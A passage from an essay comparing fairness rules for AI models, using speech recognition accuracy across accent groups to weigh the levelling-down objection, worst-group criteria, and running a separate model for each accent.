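A fourth rule is to minimise the gap between groups. Under this rule, a model that is right on 66% of commands from both groups beats A, even though it is better for neither group. In 2023, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell raised this well-known levelling-down objection against methods that make models fairer by requiring equal results. They argued instead for "levelling up" by setting minimum standards that every group must meet.

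The objection applies less directly to the worst-group rule, which treats A and the levelled-down model as tied. Developers can break the tie in A's favour by comparing results for the next-worst group. But the rule still allows large losses for some people in exchange for tiny gains for others, so it avoids levelling down only in the strict sense, where nobody gains.

Defenders of equality can reply that accuracy for one group sometimes harms another. Suppose a model picks ten applicants for interview from two groups and recognises good candidates more reliably in one of them. Those candidates take places that equally good candidates from the other group would otherwise have had a fair chance of getting. Making the model less accurate for the favoured group could then help the other group. This reply is convincing when people compete for a fixed number of places, but it doesn't justify making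 a speech recogniser worse, because nobody is worse off when it understands someone else's command.

Developers may also be able to avoid choosing between the models. If users can select their accent in the settings, the product can run A for the common accent and B for the rare one. It would then be right on 96% of commands in the common accent and 92% in the rare one, or 95.6% on average, so neither group would get lower accuracy than with A or B alone. However, developers would have to maintain two models and ask users about their accent.
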